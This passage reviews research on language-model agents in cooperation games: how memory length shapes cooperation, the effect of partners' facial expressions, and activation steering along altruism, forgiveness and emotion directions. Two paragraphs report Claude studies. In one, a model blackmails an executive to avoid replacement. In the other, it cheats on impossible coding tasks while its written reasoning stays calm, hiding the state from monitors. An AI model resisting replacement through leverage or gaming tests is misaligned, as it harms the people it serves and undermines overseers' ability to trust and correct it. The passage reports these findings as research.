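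A defection soon drops out of a two-round history, but it stays in an 80-round history for 80 rounds, along with any retaliation it provoked. Each new defection gives both agents another reason to defect. Whether longer memory has this effect depends on the rule an agent uses to turn its record into a decision. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, identify strategies that respond to several of the other player's past moves and can still sustain full cooperation, even if the other player remembers more.

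Liu and colleagues also mixed agents with long and short records. In one public goods game, they grouped a GPT-OSS-20B agent that could see two past rounds with two copies that could see 80. The first agent contributed 38 per cent of the time and the copies 5 per cent. All three had been through the same rounds, so the difference must come from how many each could see.

### Three tests of the cause

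The decline could come from the prompt's length, since models may handle long texts badly, or from the record's content. To find out which, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares this record with the ordinary short and long ones.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 2 real and 78 invented | 80 real rounds |
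|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 84 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 36 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | 97 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45 | 88 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 45 | 35 |

Length alone cannot explain the decline, because the records in the second and third columns are equally long. All five models also cooperated more with a long, friendly record (first column) than with a short one, a result that Liu and colleagues do not emphasise. Removing the bad history therefore accounts for only part of the recovery. For Gemma, hiding the older rounds raised cooperation from 10 to 51 per cent, and inventing a good past raised it to 84. The effect wore off as real rounds returned, and with 40 of them Llama 4 Scout cooperated only 12 per cent of the time.

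These agents' response was not obviously a mistake. An agent whose partner has defected in most of the last 80 rounds has good reason to expect another defection. But the partner reasons the same way, and neither cooperates first. In one explanation after 255 rounds, Gemma justified defecting by citing the other player's "unwavering behavior", which was partly a response to Gemma's own.

For the second test, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game. They selected examples for reasoning about long-term benefits, regardless of the move that followed. With 80 rounds of history, the trained model's cooperation rose from 50 to 100 per cent in the public goods game. It also rose in three games that were not part of the training: from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 in the trust game and from 17 to 96 in the traveller's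 dilemma.

This suggests that how an agent reasons about its record matters, but 98 per cent of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Liu and colleagues accept that their design reduces this possibility without eliminating it. The cooperative move had a different label in some of the other games, so they argue that the model cannot just have memorised a label. But it could have learned a general preference for whichever move helps everyone. Its partners were copies with the same training, and an agent that cooperates unconditionally does very well with copies of itself. Playing the trained model against a persistent defector would show whether it had learned foresight, because a model with foresight should eventually stop cooperating.

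In the third test, the agents gave only their move, without first reasoning in writing. Across the 28 combinations, removing reasoning raised cooperation in 17, lowered it in 4 and made no difference in 7. Many of the increases were small. The largest gap was in the trust game with 80 rounds of history, where Llama 3.3 cooperated 100 per cent of the time without reasoning and 7 per cent with it. Even without reasoning, cooperation by the two GPT-OSS models still fell steeply in several games as their records grew.

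Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of memory, because agents use reasoning to list past defections and justify retaliation. But in some cases, an agent that does not reason may just be ignoring its record. Without reasoning, Llama 3.3 contributed in every round of the public goods game even when it had no history, and Gemma never contributed at eight of the nine record lengths. Habits like these don't change in response to a partner's defections or its good behaviour.

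As the record grew from 2 to 80 rounds, words such as "betray" and "risk" remained about as frequent in the agents' written reasoning, while words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, falling by 57 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The agents apparently became less hopeful rather than more suspicious. But the change in wording may be as much a result of the breakdown of cooperation as a cause, since agents that have defected for 80 rounds have little cooperation to write about.

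### Forgetting in place of forgiving

Liu and colleagues describe a short memory as a working form of forgiveness. It is one in the game theorists' sense, because an agent that sees only two rounds can cooperate again soon after a defection. By the philosophers' standard, the agent has only forgotten, like the buyer that lost its record of the missing parts to a disk fault. The invented histories go further and deceive the agent about its partner, as if someone had led the buyer to order again by rewriting its files to show perfect deliveries.

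The difference matters when a partner takes advantage. Suppose a seller cheats on every third order and its buyer can see only the last two. Before each theft, the buyer sees two successful deliveries, so it can never learn the pattern. A buyer with a full record could forgive the first theft and still count the second and third. Most of the experiments on memory could not reveal this weakness, because the agents played copies of themselves with equally short records. There is a hint of it in the mixed groups, where the GPT-OSS-20B agent with the short memory got back only half a point for each point it contributed to the pool, while each of the other two gained half a point.

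Most of the combinations in which cooperation survived a long record are not examples of real forgiveness, because the agents cooperated in practically every round and had almost nothing to forgive. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the public goods game is a better candidate, since it cooperated about 98 per cent of the time but met some defections. With two rounds visible, it noted that another player had defected but contributed anyway, explaining that this could signal that cooperation was still possible. With 80 rounds visible, it acknowledged several past deviations but concluded that the others mostly contributed. It continued to cooperate while taking the defections into account, which a forgetful agent cannot do. However, its explanation does not treat the defections as wrongs, so it may only have been estimating what the others would do next.

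A designer can give an agent something between a full transcript and a short memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that later research study selective forgetting and summaries. A summary could record that the seller sold the parts to someone else in March, apologised and sent replacements. This would keep the offence without filling the prompt with months of retaliation. It would also include the amends, which a simple tally of defections leaves out.

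An experimenter could test whether an agent with such a summary had forgiven the seller by observing how it responds to another offence. The experimenter could let two agents return to cooperation, have one of them defect again, and vary only whether the victim's record includes the first defection. An agent that had forgiven should cooperate equally well in both cases before the second defection, but react more strongly to it when the first is on record. If it reacts the same way in both cases, it is behaving as if it had forgotten the first defection. If it cooperates less even before the second defection when the first is on record, it had not forgiven the first.

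## Experiments with language model agents: displayed emotions and altered internal states

A partner that defects may look sorry, and a victim's anger may delay its return to cooperation. Researchers have looked for similar effects in language models by showing a model its partner's facial expressions or by changing the model's internal activity directly.

### A partner with a face

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, adapted de Melo's experiments with people for language models. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Mutual cooperation gave each player 5 points, and mutual defection gave each 3. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other player got 2.

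Before the game, the model was told that its partner's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown. The partner then followed either a generous strategy, which always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection, or an extortionate one, which often exploited the model but cooperated just enough to keep it cooperating. After each round, the model saw an uncaptioned picture of the partner's face.

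| Outcome of the round | Cooperative partner's face | Competitive partner's face |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Joy | Regret |
| Partner exploited the model | Regret | Joy |
| Model exploited the partner | Anger | Anger |
| Both defected | Neutral | Neutral |

Some partners kept a neutral face throughout. A model can use the other expressions only by combining them with the outcome. Regret after mutual cooperation, for example, suggests that the partner wishes it had defected.

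The players in the first experiment were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which answer without extended reasoning. Cooperation averaged 54.6 per cent with partners that showed cooperative expressions and 43.6 per cent with those that showed competitive ones. These averages apparently include people from an earlier study, whose results the analysis pooled with those of the models. The expressions affected Gemini most, accounting for about 11 per cent of the variation in its cooperation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 1 per cent for Claude and 3 per cent for GPT-4o.

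The second experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which reason at length before answering. They cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. The faces made no significant difference overall but had a small effect on Gemini 3.

The reasoning models could interpret the faces. Before each move, the experimenters asked them how likely the partner was to cooperate, and the expressions affected their answers about as much as they had affected the older models' answers. In one game, Claude wrote that an exploitative partner's regretful face "suggests genuine remorse", but it retaliated anyway and planned to cooperate again once the partner did.

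### When a face makes a difference

De Melo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely on a partner's displayed emotion when better evidence is missing or contradictory, such as when a partner with a bad reputation behaves generously. The models mostly ignored a face that contradicted both the partner's reputation and its strategy. That fits the suggestion, but it would also happen if they ignored faces altogether when choosing a move. The last round provides better evidence, and the table shows how many times out of ten each model cooperated in that round with a generous partner.

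| Partner's reputation and expression | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, cooperative face | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cooperative, competitive face | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Unknown, cooperative face | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Unknown, competitive face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Competitive, cooperative face | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Competitive, competitive face | 10 | 0 | 0 |

For Gemini 3, the face mattered most when the partner lacked a good reputation, as de Melo and colleagues' explanation predicts. But this result comes from one model with ten games per row, and the other two models' behavior never varied.

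GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round, although it often expected its partner to cooperate. When the partner had a cooperative reputation and a cooperative face, its expectation of cooperation averaged 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. A seller whose buyer behaves this way should therefore avoid announcing which order will be the last.

The models also had a simpler reason to ignore the faces. The experimenters varied them independently of the partner's strategy, so a partner that looked sorry was no more likely to cooperate next time. A model could have noticed this over 20 rounds. But the reasoning models were evidently not discarding every uninformative cue. Reputation was just as uninformative, yet they cooperated 61.9 per cent of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5 per cent with those of bad reputation.

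The older models' sensitivity to emotion was probably due in part to confusion. De Melo and colleagues also ran a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time and still reacted to faces and reputations that should have been irrelevant. The reasoning models cooperated in every round.

It isn't clear that reasoning caused the difference between the generations, which also differ in size, training data and safety training. The reasoning models had to explain every move, while the older models did not in their main runs, and explaining a choice may itself make a model focus more on strategy. The second experiment had 10 games per condition instead of 39, so it could more easily miss a weak effect. With their reasoning reduced to a minimum, the newer models still cooperated almost perfectly in the harmony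 game, which suggests that at least some of the improvement came from training.

### Adding a direction to a model's activity

A face gives an agent evidence that it can interpret or disregard, whereas steering changes the agent's own processing. A language model handles text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called an activation. If a concept such as altruism changes these numbers in a consistent way, researchers can calculate that change and add it to the activations to steer the model.

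Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights. They had it answer 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes with instructions to put others first and sometimes with instructions to put itself first. Another model rated how altruistic each answer was, and they kept the pairs in which the ratings confirmed the intended contrast. The direction for altruism is the average difference between the two kinds of answer:

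x = the average of (P_i − N_i) over all pairs i

where P_i is the activation for the altruistic answer in pair i and N_i is the activation for the self-interested one. They took both from layer 20 of the model's 28. While the model generates a new answer, they replace each activation a at that layer with

a + βx

where β sets the strength. A positive β steers towards altruism and a negative one away from it.

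Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for altruistic answers and (1, 2) for self-interested ones. The direction x would be the difference between these averages, (2, −1). With β at 0.5, adding 0.5 times x to an activation of (4, 4) would give (5, 3.5). The prompt stays the same, so any systematic change in the model's choices comes from the added numbers. Such a change would show that the direction has an effect, but the direction may represent more than altruism, such as a generally kinder tone.

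### Generous choices and forgiving words

In a game where the model could give any part of $100 to another player, it gave $15 on average without steering and $55 when steered towards altruism with β at 3. Steering away from altruism had weaker effects, and beyond a certain strength it made the model *more* generous. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite direction from altruism.

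The model's words sometimes changed more than its choices. In another game, it had cost the other player $100 and chose how much to repay. As β rose from 0 to 5, the altruism ratings of its answers tripled, but its payments rose by only half. A victim that judged the apology by its wording would overestimate how much the model would repay.

The gap between the model's words and its choices was wider for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built this direction in the same way, from answers that favoured second chances and restoring trust over holding grudges. They tested it in eight situations, including trust games after a betrayal and a game in which the model could pay $5 to deduct $15 from a player that had taken too much. Steering towards forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving in all eight. But its choices became less forgiving in the trust games, the punishment game and a game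 about choosing a partner.

In the trust games, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence carefully and sent around $30 as a first step. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and point out the possible gains from investing.

This is less contradictory than it looks, at least in the trust games. Vasalou and Pitt's definition allows a victim to forgive an offender without trusting it again, so a victim who has forgiven could still make a small first payment. Sun and Zhang's description of the trait combines forgiveness with renewed trust, and their direction may too. The punishment game is harder to explain this way, because someone who has forgiven should have less reason to pay for retaliation. The description also leaves out the belief that the act was wrong, so the direction does not separate forgiving from excusing.

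Sun and Zhang also made directions for what the model expects of others. Steering along these changed the model's predictions about whether another player would be generous or forgiving, and did so more reliably than steering along the directions for its own behaviour. The two kinds of direction partly overlapped. The logic of trust similarly distinguishes an agent's own preferences from its beliefs about the other agent's preferences, and trust depends on those beliefs. The test measured only predictions. A closer test of trust would steer the model's expectations and measure how much money it sends.

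These results come from one small model making single decisions. GPT-4.1-mini rated both the examples used to build the directions and the answers they produced. Strong steering made the answers less coherent, and the small model occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

### Emotion steering in small models

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 small models towards anger, happiness, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise. They derived the steering directions from people's descriptions of events that had caused these emotions. The models then made choices in seven kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The scenarios came from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II and from invented workplace situations.

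Lin and colleagues measured how far steering moved each decision, as a percentage of the range of possible answers. They also measured how far it moved decisions in the direction that research on people predicts, counting moves the other way as negative. For comparison, they steered the models in random directions. The table gives average results for five of the models when they answered without first reasoning in writing.

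| Model | Total shift, emotion | Total shift, random | Shift in human direction, emotion | Shift in human direction, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7 | 23.8 | 7.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.9 | 15.6 | 7.4 | −0.3 |
| Zamba2 2.7B | 28.9 | 29.4 | 5.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.8 | 16.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.8 | 23.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Random directions changed decisions about as much as emotional ones did. Most of the total shift is therefore evidence that these models are easily disturbed, and is little evidence about emotion. The emotional directions also tended to shift decisions as people's would shift, but this tendency was small and almost absent in Gemma 3.

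The tendency also depended on the game, and was strongest when models decided whether to accept another player's proposed split of money. In a bidding game where players can keep raising their bids to avoid admitting a loss, several models moved slightly in the opposite direction from people.

There is also some doubt about whether the directions induced the intended emotions. In a separate check on Qwen2.5 models, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time and asked the model to choose a word for its current state. Steering towards fear made "fear" the most likely answer at no more than 7 of the 88 layers at any steering strength. For happiness, the maximum was 29 layers.

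Reasoning in writing increased the total shift in 18 of the 23 models. Lin and colleagues suggest that a bias can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. Reasoning often increased the effect of steering in random directions too, so the accumulation may not be specific to emotion. The increase does not conflict with de Melo and colleagues' finding that faces had little effect on reasoning models, because an agent can examine a partner's expression and decide to disregard it, whereas steering alters the reasoning itself.

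### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had it write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. They found a characteristic pattern of activity, or vector, for each emotion, and similar emotions had similar vectors.

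The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When researchers varied only the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose approached a lethal level. When the model compared pairs of tasks, it tended to prefer the one that activated positive emotions. Steering the model towards those emotions as it read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

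In a fictional scenario, the model worked as a company's email assistant. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Moderate steering towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

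An agent's words may not reveal these states. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. A buyer that monitored a seller's messages for desperation could therefore miss it.

The study examined one agent at a time and did not measure cooperation between agents. It leaves open whether the "angry" vector becomes active when a partner defects, and whether that activity delays a return to cooperation.

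These findings also do not show that the model feels anything. Anthropic says so, and uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by these representations. In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) also separates the two questions, asking if a state has the causes and effects of a pleasant or unpleasant one, regardless of whether anything experiences it. The logical definitions of emotion are also about causes and effects, so they can be compared with these findings without settling the question of feeling.

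### Whether appraisal causes these states

In the logics, the buyer is angry because of how it judges the seller's action. Some of Anthropic's examples look like appraisals of this kind. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help getting young, low-income customers to use a product more, a request that violates a standard the model applies. The "surprised" vector became active when a user referred to an attached contract but there was no attachment, which violates an expectation.

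Examples like these do not show which judgement produced the response. A direct test would change one element at a time. For example, the model could read one version in which the buyer's parts never arrived because of a flood, and another in which the seller sold them to someone else. The "angry" vector should respond much more to the second version.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that the findings partly support appraisal. But they think a consistent vector for each emotion looks more like knowledge of the concept than the emotion itself, since brain activity during the same human emotion varies between people and occasions. This variation matters little to the logics, which define anger by beliefs and desires, however a system implements them. The distinction between a concept and an emotion matters more, because a model can represent a customer's anger without judging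 that anyone has wronged the model.

Steering makes the comparison harder because it bypasses appraisal. Adding an "angry" vector does not in itself give the buyer the belief that the seller sold its parts, so under the logical definitions the buyer is not angry unless steering also changes its beliefs. Steering experiments can show a state's effects, but not that the state arises from the beliefs those definitions require.

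### What the states are about and whose they are

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out that some emotions differ mainly in what they are about. Anger, for example, is a response to a slight against oneself, and indignation is a response to the violation of a norm. The logical definition of anger has variables for the wrongdoer, the action and the result, which a direction for "angry" lacks. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) simplifies further by representing a model's emotional state with three numbers, for pleasantness, arousal and dominance.

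The missing information could be elsewhere in the model's activity. If a buyer deals with two sellers and only one cheats, the "angry" vector might become active when the buyer considers the cheat's next offer but not the other seller's. That would be good evidence that the state is about someone. If the vector were equally active for both offers, the state would be more like a bad mood.

It is also unclear whose emotions the vectors represent. The model has separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but it uses the same ones whether the speaker is Claude, a user or a character in a story. Williams argues that the vectors could be closer to beliefs about a character's emotions, which the model then acts out, even when the character is Claude. The vectors are also active when a user asks Claude to play someone sad.

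An acted grudge might predict cooperation as well as a real one, as long as the agent's role stays the same. But if the buyer's grudge is part of a role, it might disappear when the operator gives the agent a new role.

### Whether they last

Anthropic describes the vectors as mainly "local", meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, not a continuous record of Claude's emotional state. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt at a programming task and fell once the tests passed. So a state can build up over an episode, at least while the earlier failures remain in the model's context.

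Goldenberg and Gross require an emotion to reorganise processing, as human fear does by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions for as long as the episode lasts. They argue that Claude's representations change its output without doing this. Williams is more cautious and leaves open whether such states bias a model's attention, memory or judgement, because none of the main studies, including Anthropic's, tested for these effects.

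Forgiveness requires resentment that lasts even longer, and the logical definitions of anger did not provide this either. A language model might produce the "angry" state anew each time it rereads its record of the theft. Zare would count this as resentment only if the remembered injury had also changed the agent's lasting expectations and commitments.

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tried storing the emotional state itself. Glover recorded part of the activity of a very small model (one billion parameters) during an experience and added it back when a similar situation arose. The model made good choices 52 per cent of the time when it received only a written summary of the experience, and 80 per cent when it received both the summary and the stored activity. The stored activity alone did not significantly improve its choices. The experiment was exploratory, and larger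 models may respond differently.

The design keeps the memory of an event separate from the reaction to it, as a model of forgiveness must. A buyer built this way could keep its written record of the theft but stop adding back the anger once the seller had made amends. Glover's fear-conditioning test used memories of dangerous and safe places, so it does not show whether this would work for anger at a partner that had cheated.
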